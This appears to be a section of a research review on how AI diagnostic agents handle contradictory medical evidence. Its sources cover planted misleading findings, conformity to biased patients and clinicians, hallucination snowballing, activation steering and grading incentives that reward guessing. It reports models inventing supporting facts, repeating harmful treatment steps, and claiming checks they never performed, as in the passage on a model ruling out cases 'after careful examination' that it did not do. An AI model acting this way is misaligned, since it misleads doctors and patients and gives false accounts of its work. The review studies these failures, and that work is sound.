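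Braitsch and colleagues also followed diagnoses across the rounds and found that, of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the last round. They call this anchoring, but it isn't good evidence that the models ignored contradictory results, because the last round demanded a more specific diagnosis, so a model could improve its answer and still fall short. Models also obtained only about a quarter of the information available in that round. The agents that Gogleva and colleagues tested usually had the useful evidence and failed to act on it, whereas many of these models never asked for it. The models also differed a lot, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its initial errors and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

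A designer can also tell an agent when to doubt a normal result. One instruction in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) covers a patient whose notes describe an earlier genetic test as normal, although the agent's own data contain a variant that the test should have detected. The agent has to report both the normal result and the variant, flag a possible false negative and recommend confirmation. It isn't explaining the result away, because the variant gives it a reason to doubt the test.

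### A misleading finding planted in the record

OncoRounds lets each model choose what to see, so two models rarely face the same contradiction. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every model the same evidence in the same order. It splits each of 1,050 published case reports into about 26 short observations. After each observation, the model must either wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and choosing ends the case. The team marked the point in each case at which the evidence rules out every diagnosis except the correct one, and included a case only if three other language models agreed on that point.

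For 318 of the cases, Feng and colleagues picked one of the wrong diagnoses as a target and planted a finding that supports it. They did this in pairs:

1. They wrote a weak and a strong version of the misleading finding. The two versions matched in type of evidence, direction and format, and differed in how much they supported the target.
2. They inserted both versions at the same place in the same case: early on, one turn before the evidence became sufficient, or one turn after.
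3. They compared the model's behaviour on the two versions.

The team included the weak version because almost any added line can change a model's reply. When they added either a repeated finding or irrelevant text, neither of which adds information about the diagnosis, the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Comparing a planted finding with no finding would have mixed this instability with the effect of the evidence.

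In the worst-affected of the nine models, all from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, inserting the strong version early reduced final accuracy by 26.7 percentage points compared with the weak one. The strong version also raised the models' belief in the target, which the team measured by copying the conversation, forcing the copy to begin an answer, and reading off the probability of each of the ten diagnoses. Some of this increase remained after all the original evidence had arrived. Even a finding inserted after the evidence was already sufficient moved belief towards the target and made the correct diagnosis less likely to rank first at the end.

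Bayes' rule requires some persistence. The models could not know that the planted finding was false, and a real finding remains relevant when others appear. Suppose the original evidence leaves the target diagnosis with odds of 1 to 99, and the weak and strong findings have likelihood ratios of 2 and 20. The target's final probability should then be about 2% with the weak finding and 17% with the strong one. If the original evidence is far more decisive and leaves odds of 1 to 9,999, the probabilities should be about 0.02% and 0.2%, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. The lingering belief is therefore a mistake only to the extent that the original evidence excludes the target. By the benchmark's definition it does, but people checked only some of the cases, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that individual boundaries may be imprecise.

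Models may also have lost accuracy because they often stopped reading too early. In a separate comparison of five models under strong misleading evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the target in 27% of cases before the corrective evidence arrived, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 66%. In these cases the models committed to a hypothesis before they saw anything that contradicted it, so the errors don't show them neglecting a contradictory finding.

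To test how much early answers matter, Feng and colleagues took cases where a model had answered too soon and replaced each early attempt with "wait" until the evidence was sufficient. They then let the model decide freely. Accuracy in these cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, so the models could evidently use the later findings once they had them. However, because each blocked attempt became a "wait", the models probably had no earlier diagnosis of their own in front of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it had already written "appendicitis" in its notes and then read a negative scan.

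Longer reasoning made early answers more common. With their "thinking" modes on, seven models answered before the evidence was sufficient in 94% to nearly 100% of cases, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73% to 37%. Shuffling the findings that came before the evidence became sufficient also changed the final outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, even though models that reached that point had nearly the same beliefs in either order.

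The researchers planted the false findings, and the models could reply only with "wait" or a diagnosis, so the models fabricated no evidence here. Because they gave no written reasoning, we can't tell whether they ignored the contradicting findings or explained them away. The experiment does show that one misleading line in a record can have a lasting effect on a diagnosis. A line that an agent invented might have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

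### Keeping an answer and accepting a better one

An agent that never gives up a diagnosis will fail whenever its first guess is wrong, but one that gives up too easily will abandon correct diagnoses. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models for both problems using three sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They started each question with two options and introduced the others one at a time. At each turn, the model could keep its answer or switch to the new suggestion.

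They measured three abilities:

- **Positive conviction** is keeping the correct answer as wrong ones come up.
- **Negative conviction** is keeping "none of the above" when the researchers have removed the correct answer and every suggestion is wrong.
- **Flexibility** is moving from "none of the above" to the correct answer when it finally appears.

A model passes a conviction test only if it holds its answer at every turn, so small chances of error add up. A model with a 93% chance of choosing correctly at each of three turns gets all three right only about 80% of the time ($0.93^3 \approx 0.80$). It may do better if it sees all four options together. Of the 17 models, 14 ended up less accurate on questions from the US medical licensing exam when the options came one at a time, as did 16 on questions from Indian entrance exams.

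Models were less likely to keep a correct "none of the above" than a correct named diagnosis. On the US exam questions, the step-by-step format lowered the average rate of correct answers by 16.4 percentage points and the rate of correct abstentions by 32.4 points. On difficult published cases from the JAMA journals, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points when defending a correct answer and 29.5 points when defending a correct abstention.

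In the flexibility test, some models switched from "none of the above" to a suggested diagnosis about as often when the suggestion was incorrect as when it was correct, at rates of up to 50%. Guo and colleagues call this blind switching. Such a switch has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is no evidence that the new diagnosis is right.

The patient's details stay the same throughout these conversations, and the only new thing is the suggestion. The model gives up a supported answer without any new evidence against it, which is close to the opposite of defending a diagnosis against a negative scan. This behavior is therefore different from neglecting a contradictory result, explaining it away, or fabricating evidence. The same model could have both problems. It might, for instance, abandon a diagnosis after a user's suggestion but keep one that a laboratory result contradicts, and a test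 of conviction that uses only suggestions would miss the second problem.

### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess a single step in diagnosis, which is judging how much a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and one new finding. *The script concordance test* (Custers, 2018) describes a scale for rating the finding's effect, from −2 (it rules out, or almost rules out, the diagnosis) through 0 (no change) to +2 (the diagnosis is certain or almost certain). The score depends on how many members of an expert panel gave the same rating. If six of ten experts rate a normal CT scan at −2 for appendicitis and three rate it at −1, an answer of −2 earns full credit and −1 earns partial credit.

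McCoy and colleagues gave language models this kind of test, with 750 questions, in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* says the questions came from ten datasets across several specialties and the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, a post on a medical education company's blog, reports that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents (doctors in specialist training) and attending physicians. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* also reports that they often did worse than senior residents, and attributes this to overconfidence.

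ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports McCoy's conclusion that advanced models overestimate the relevance of trivial details and fail to update their conclusions when a patient's information changes. The first error is overreacting to evidence, as the models that Igoe and colleagues tested did with biological findings, and the second is neglecting it. A total score doesn't show which error a model made, because an answer loses credit for being too far from the panel's in either direction.

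The panel may also be wrong. The practitioners who read a negative mammogram as no evidence, for example, would have set a poor standard for scoring answers about mammograms. Like the gene-network probes, a script concordance test supplies the diagnosis and requires a very short reply, so it shows only whether a model can judge a contradiction that has been pointed out to it.

*Ask WhAI* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents played clinicians from different disciplines and discussed a patient with sudden neuropsychiatric symptoms. New data alone didn't change the agents' beliefs, but prompts that forced them to reflect on the inconsistencies did. A working agent usually gets no such prompt. The agents also sometimes treated a missing finding as a negative one. Benchmark designers have started to check for such errors. In *MedConsultBench* (2026), a language model judges whether a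 medical agent correctly uses negative findings to exclude diseases or make them less likely.

### When the diagnosis comes from a patient or a doctor

The wrong hypothesis can also come from a person, as it did in Xiao and Yu's search experiment. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) took 1,273 questions from the US licensing exam and had GPT-4o-mini play the patient in a three-round consultation. In the standard version, the patient describes the case neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believes one of the wrong answers, emphasises whatever supports it and keeps to it throughout. They instructed this patient to leave contradictory facts in the conversation but to play them down.

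All six models did worse with the biased patient.

| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

Each question has four options, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing when the patient favoured one of them. These models are all old, and the two strongest lost the least accuracy.

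Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's preferred diagnosis, which they take as a sign of systematic conformity. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each question has three wrong answers, and a model that chose among them at random would match the patient in a third of its errors. The team also gave the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which would attract extra errors even if no patient argued for it. The drop in accuracy is more convincing because it was measured on the same questions with and without the bias.

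The models most likely neglected the contradictory facts or explained them away. When Zuo and colleagues gave the full consultation record to a second model, o1-mini, and let it make the final diagnosis, accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 39 percentage points for most of the models. The record must often have contained the necessary facts, so omissions by the biased patient can't fully explain the errors. The final answer was a single letter, so the scores don't show whether the models neglected the contradictory facts, explained them away or fabricated evidence.

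Doctors can mislead a model in the same way. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used 21 configurations of the models, some of which differed only in how much reasoning they allowed. Each model first worked on the case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was told to do its own analysis. The expert version of the list included the correct diagnosis, while the adversarial version left it out and included some steps that could have harmed the patient.

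On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's list and 5.4 points less often with the adversarial list. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 configurations. Lopez and colleagues point out that the gain partly reflects copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. The loss is harder to explain by copying, because a model could add its own diagnosis to the clinician's, and the case record still contained all the findings that pointed to the correct one.

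Losses varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points with the adversarial list, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that reasoning made diagnoses worse, but their models had a different task. They had to decide whether to wait for more evidence, and those that reasoned at length usually didn't wait. Lopez and colleagues' models were given the whole case, and more reasoning may help a model weigh evidence it already has.

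Models also repeated harmful steps from the clinician's plan. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at high reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro would probably have recommended most of the harmful steps it repeated even without seeing the plan, since seeing it raised the model's overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point.

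Lopez and colleagues worry mainly that a clinician's ideas can reappear in the model's output "as though it were the product of independent analysis". A doctor may then mistake their own suspicion for a second opinion. The model hasn't fabricated evidence, since a diagnosis or a recommended test is not a finding, but the repetition could give the doctor's hypothesis the same kind of false support.

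A model may notice a false assumption but correct it only briefly. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians looked at ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the rest answered the question. The physicians also found that when a question assumed a particular diagnosis, such as lymphoma, models tended to discuss that diagnosis without first asking about the patient's other symptoms, which might have contradicted it.

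### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, Hager and colleagues gave Llama 2-era models laboratory results with the normal range for each test, and asked whether each result was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat correctly classified only 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones. This is a more basic problem than defending a diagnosis against contradictory findings, because a model can't defend a diagnosis against a result it can't interpret. Normal results often count against a diagnosis, yet removing all of them generally made the models' diagnoses more accurate. Withholding whole categories of evidence also generally improved accuracy. For example, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 percentage points when it received only the patient's history and the imaging reports.

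Newer models usually benefit from more evidence. Mass General Brigham reports that most of the models its researchers tested on standardised cases became more accurate when they received laboratory and imaging results. According to Medical Economics, the study covered 21 models and 29 cases. With complete information, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to produce an adequate list of alternative diagnoses more than 80% of the time. That weakness matters for revision, because an agent with no alternatives has nothing to compare its diagnosis with when a test comes back negative.

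A more recent agent also compares better with doctors. Hager and colleagues' models were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than four hospital doctors who read the same records. Bao and colleagues report that four physicians in an earlier study correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 emergency admissions. Bao's agent, which writes no text, reached 84.6% after adjustment to match that study's mix of diseases.

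Bao and colleagues also checked which results their agent depended on. When they withheld two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes, its accuracy on patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, but withholding imaging reports or routine blood tests made no difference. The agent was clearly using the enzyme results, which could not be said of most models in 2024.

The agent still made a striking error with one patient, who had abdominal pain shortly after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The surgery practically ruled out cholecystitis, which is inflammation of the gallbladder, but from the history alone the agent gave it a probability of 0.89. It gave pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs and the true diagnosis, only 0.05. The probability of an embolism rose to 0.45 by the time the agent had seen an abdominal CT scan, and to 0.96 after a chest CT.

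## How commitment to an answer produces false supporting statements

An agent can ignore a negative scan by leaving it out of its reasoning, but to invent tenderness over the appendix it has to write a new sentence, and something must make that sentence likely. Possible causes include the way language models produce text, their settling on an answer before they reason, and training that rewards answering over admitting ignorance. Most experiments on these causes used short questions rather than patient cases.

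### A stated diagnosis makes agreeing statements more likely

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $c$, the probability of a text with tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$ is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each token a language model writes depends on the prompt and on every earlier token, including the model's own. A diagnosis the model has just written therefore affects the rest of the text, much as a line in the patient's record does.

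Doctors usually write down why they reached a diagnosis, so a note that names appendicitis tends to mention typical findings of appendicitis. Suppose that 60% of the notes naming appendicitis in a model's training text also mention tenderness over the appendix, compared with 10% of other notes on abdominal pain. Once the model has written "appendicitis", it is then much more likely to mention tenderness, whether or not anyone examined this patient. The negative scan is also in the context, and it makes sentences such as "appendicitis is now unlikely" more probable. We can't tell from these percentages which influence is stronger.

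Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested what happens after a model commits to a wrong answer. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets asked whether a number is prime, whether a US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The researchers chose questions that are too hard to answer in a single step, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. Scores could fall far below 50% because every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that favoured the other answer got most of them wrong.

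Whenever a model answered wrongly, it then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim on its own, in a new session. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. The researchers used the term "hallucination snowballing" for when a model makes an early mistake and then adds further mistakes, which it would otherwise avoid, to stay consistent with the first.

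Those percentages may overstate the models' knowledge. Every claim in the check was false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would have done well without any knowledge of the facts. That tendency can't explain all of the results, though. When the team asked whether Senator John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered no and correctly named Bowdoin as his college.

The invented flights are the closest match to evidence fabrication. The prompt listed every flight, so any other flight in a response had no source. In one response, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then planned the next leg of the journey around the invented one.

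That response came from a version of the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering. This eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a claim that it rejected when asked separately. Reasoning first prevented many early commitments, but a model could still make a false step in its reasoning and then support it with more false claims.

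Some diagnostic agents are designed to commit to an answer too early. LA-CDM, for example, gives its diagnosis before any reasoning. Models can still abandon a stated hypothesis, however. Those that Gogleva and colleagues tested nearly always did so when the prompt explicitly described the contradiction.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Asking a model for its reasoning first would help less if it had already settled on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers that were already fixed in a model's internal state before it wrote its reasoning. They studied five small open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism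 or whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. The team recorded the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They then built a simple predictor, known as a difference-of-means probe:

1. They let the model finish its response to each of 500 training questions and sorted the questions by its final answer, "yes" or "no".
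2. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the activations in each group, giving $\mu_{\text{yes}}^{(\ell)}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}^{(\ell)}$, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w^{(\ell)} = \mu_{\text{yes}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{no}}^{(\ell)}$$

3. For each new question $j$, they measured how closely its activation $x_j$ pointed in the same direction as $w$:

$$s_j^{(\ell)} = \cos\left(x_j^{(\ell)}, w^{(\ell)}\right) = \frac{x_j^{(\ell)} \cdot w^{(\ell)}}{\lVert x_j^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert w^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

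A high score predicts that the model will eventually answer "yes". The team measured the quality of these predictions with AUC, the probability that a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | AUC, lowest to highest model | Average change in accuracy when the model reasons first |
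|---|---|---|
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

The probe did worst on the logic puzzles, and Cox and colleagues suggest that this is because models work out those answers while they reason. This doesn't fully explain the results on the sports questions, where reasoning helped about as much but the final answer was easier to predict.

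The probe probably detects the answer the model is going to give rather than the correct one. On the anachronism task, Gemma 2 2B answered only 77% of the questions correctly, yet the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would have mispredicted the model's answer whenever the model was wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the models needed their written reasoning. When they replaced it with "...", the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they edited the reasoning to imply the opposite answer, models changed their answers much more often, in 52% to 78% of cases on the anachronism questions. Later text that contradicts an early answer, such as a negative scan, can therefore override it.

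### Steering a model towards the wrong answer

A probe can predict an answer without having found anything that causes it. To test for a cause, Cox and colleagues changed the activations while the model was writing. At the layer $\ell^*$ where the probe worked best, they added a multiple of the probe direction to the activation of every token after the prompt:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(\ell^*)} = x_t^{(\ell^*)} + \alpha\, w^{(\ell^*)}$$

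A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it towards "no". The experiment used questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed the model towards the wrong answer, with strengths of up to 20.

Any large disturbance might confuse a model, and a confused model guessing between two options would change its answer about half the time. As a control, the team therefore repeated the experiment with a random direction $r$, as long as $w$ but at right angles to it:

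$$r \cdot w = 0, \qquad \lVert r \rVert = \lVert w \rVert$$

In all five models, the probe direction changed answers more often than random directions did. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two largest, because random directions affected them less.

In one of the sports questions, the model had to judge whether a sentence that placed the footballer Lionel Messi in basketball was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true fact and answered correctly. When the researchers steered it towards "yes" with $\alpha = 8$, it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible. They had steered only the answer, so the model supplied the false supporting statement itself.

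To find out how common this was, the researchers had GPT-5-mini check the reasoning in cases where steering had changed the answer. It judged whether the reasoning contained a false statement, and whether the conclusion would follow if all the statements were true.

| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All statements are true** | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
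| **At least one statement is false** | Confabulation | Hallucination |

Here "hallucination" means only reasoning that is both false and incoherent, which is narrower than the usual sense.

In one case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. It repeated this correctly but then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. A diagnostic agent would do something similar if it accurately reported a negative scan but still diagnosed appendicitis.

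One case of confabulation is closer to fabricating evidence. In a puzzle given to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Mel had finished a golf tournament above Ada. The steered model repeated this, wrote that it "means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada had won. The argument is valid if one accepts the false statement, so a reader would have to check that statement against the puzzle to find the error. Likewise, a doctor can't tell from an agent's argument alone that the tenderness it cites is missing from the record.

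Incoherence was more common than confabulation. The researchers had the judge label a random sample of 200 responses twice. The first time, it labelled 108 as incoherent, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. Incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger, so these proportions partly depend on the steering strengths the researchers chose. The judge gave the same label both times for 81.5% of the sample, which shows that it was fairly consistent but not that its labels were correct.

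### How closely steering resembles a real commitment

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence of intact reasoning, because a model has to select false statements that fit the conclusion. But the probe direction may represent a general concept such as "plausible" rather than the model's answer. Adding that concept to every token could make the model treat the sentence about Messi as plausible from the start. It would then write that Messi plays basketball for that reason, not to support an answer.

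They agree that the probe probably picks up concepts of this kind. For the anachronism task, they found "impossible" among the words most closely associated with the probe directions. They still consider it reasonable to call such a concept a pre-committed answer, provided that it determines what the model answers. Either way, someone checking a diagnosis faces a false statement that fits the conclusion and has no source. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy, because telling a model to consider other answers might help if it is defending one, but not if it has misjudged the facts.

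The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly affected whether the model wrote "yes" or "no". This direct effect could explain the cases where the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. It can't easily explain confabulation, because the false statement came before the answer. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate these effects, but the team left that experiment for future work.

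A bigger limitation is that the researchers imposed the commitment by adding a vector to the models' activations. A diagnostic agent forms a hypothesis such as appendicitis from the patient's history, and it can name many diseases instead of answering yes or no. The experiment shows that small models can produce false support when pushed towards a wrong answer, but not how often they do so without the push.

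The results were also much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The probe predicted its answers considerably less well on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed only slightly more answers than steering in a random direction. These weaker results are a serious obstacle to applying the findings to current agents, which usually run on reasoning models. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models mostly settle on an answer during the written reasoning. They still expect these models to rationalise, because a model that starts out confident may do better to trust its first answer than a mistaken step in its reasoning. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

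### Rationalisation without steering

Models sometimes rationalise even when nobody has tampered with them or suggested an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". One answer in each pair must be yes and the other no. The models answered each question ten times and explained their reasoning.

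When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it correctly reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no again, arguing that "south of" is not meaningful between places on different continents. In a larger run of 200 responses to each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

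Random mistakes would also produce some contradictory answers, so the team counted a pair as a failure only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04%, or two pairs.

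In many of these pairs, the models changed the facts. A model might give the same film two different release dates, each supporting the answer it was leaning towards. Among the eight models with enough failures to analyse, a median of 52% of the failed pairs had different facts but the same type of argument. In another 18%, only the argument changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what causes what. The wording of a question might affect which date a model recalls, and the date might then determine the answer without any bias towards one. Differences in recall can't explain the pairs in which a model used the same facts but switched its argument. The team also found that activations partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began, as one would expect if the answer came first. Either recall or bias could still explain the changed facts.

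Longer reasoning made one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, slightly worse. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, it gave at least one response without a clear answer on 27.1% of the questions, often because it lacked information. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%. The researchers read some of the longer responses and found that the model had invented reasons to answer yes or no where it had previously declined. An agent that has an unclear scan and can reason at length could plausibly invent reasons too.

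Models also claimed to have done work they hadn't. One mathematics problem asked which positive whole numbers $n$ give the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time without extended reasoning, tried one set of values for $n = 2$. It then ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards "after careful examination of the constraints", though its response contained no such examination. The conclusion happened to be right. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid, much as GPT-4 had rejected its own false factors. A diagnostic agent would be making a similar kind of claim if it reported a patient examination that nobody had performed.

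### Reasons written after the answer

Developers sometimes commit a model to an answer on purpose. When they have many questions with good answers but no reasoning, they show a model both the question and the answer, have it write the steps in between, and train other models on the result. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much a visible answer shapes this reasoning.

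They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning, and how much easier the reasoning makes the answer to predict. A further measure, trajectory anchoring, covers the writing process itself. Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning, with $R_{<t}$ standing for the part written before token $t$. Let $H$ be the entropy of the next token, which is higher when the model is less sure what comes next. Then

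$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\left[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\right]$$

This is the average drop in uncertainty that comes from seeing the answer. If it is zero, the answer made the model no more certain about what to write next.

One way to try to reduce this dependence is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. On scores rescaled for comparison, this instruction lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score for shared words only slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, and raised its trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues liken this to people thinking of a white bear after being told not to, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. This is only an analogy, but the results do show that a model can hide an answer and still depend on it.

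Peng and colleagues' results show that a known answer affects reasoning throughout, but not that the model invents facts to reach it. The study didn't count false statements, and reasoning can depend on the answer without being false, since even a valid proof is easier to predict if one knows what it proves.

They also found that training on such reasoning can do harm. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. After training on reasoning written with the answers visible, it scored 33.3%. Part of the drop came from the training data, which contained little comparable mathematics, and even the team's best alternative reached only 44.2%. They attribute the rest to a style of reasoning in which the model moves confidently to a conclusion without exploring other possibilities. That style would be a problem in a diagnostic agent, which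 has to be ready to change its diagnosis after each test.

### Why grading rewards a guess

An agent that said "I can't tell yet" would have no diagnosis to defend. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models rarely say this because of how developers train and test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

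"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair response containing made-up content. Developers try to do well on these benchmarks, so they may end up preferring models that guess.

Their proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points, so the average score for answering would be

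$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure scores higher on average by saying "I don't know".

This argument explains early commitment better than invented findings. Many tests of medical skill also require a diagnosis. In Braitsch and colleagues' leukaemia case, Gemini 3.1 Pro made up a mutation just after concluding that it had to answer, as a student might in an exam.

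The argument needs a further step to explain the mutation itself. If a grader scores only the final diagnosis, an invented finding doesn't lower the score. If the grader also reads the explanation, a convincing invention might raise it. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders sometimes accept wrong answers that sound right. But their argument concerns a model's choice between answering and abstaining, and they don't measure whether graders reward false supporting details.

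### How often current models guess

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions} - \text{correct answers}}$$

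| Model | Date of result | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

The November figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Because the effort settings differ, small gaps between models may not mean much, but a range from 4% to 59% is too wide to dismiss.

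A model's guessing rate doesn't show how much it knows. GPT-6.2 Astra has a high rate, but according to Artificial Analysis, only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. The lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate can also change quickly between versions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that it fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Developers therefore seem able to change how often models guess without waiting for more knowledgeable models.

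Some of the incentives have changed too. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index, and gives a further 5% to avoiding wrong guesses. For a model with accuracy $a$ and guessing rate $g$, these weights imply that one more guess raises the score only if its chance of being right is greater than

$$\frac{1}{2(1-a) + (1-g)}$$

If the model gets 60% of the questions right and guesses on half of the rest, the threshold is about 77%, whereas it would be zero if only accuracy were scored. The change is only partial, because other tests in the same index still score each answer as right or wrong.

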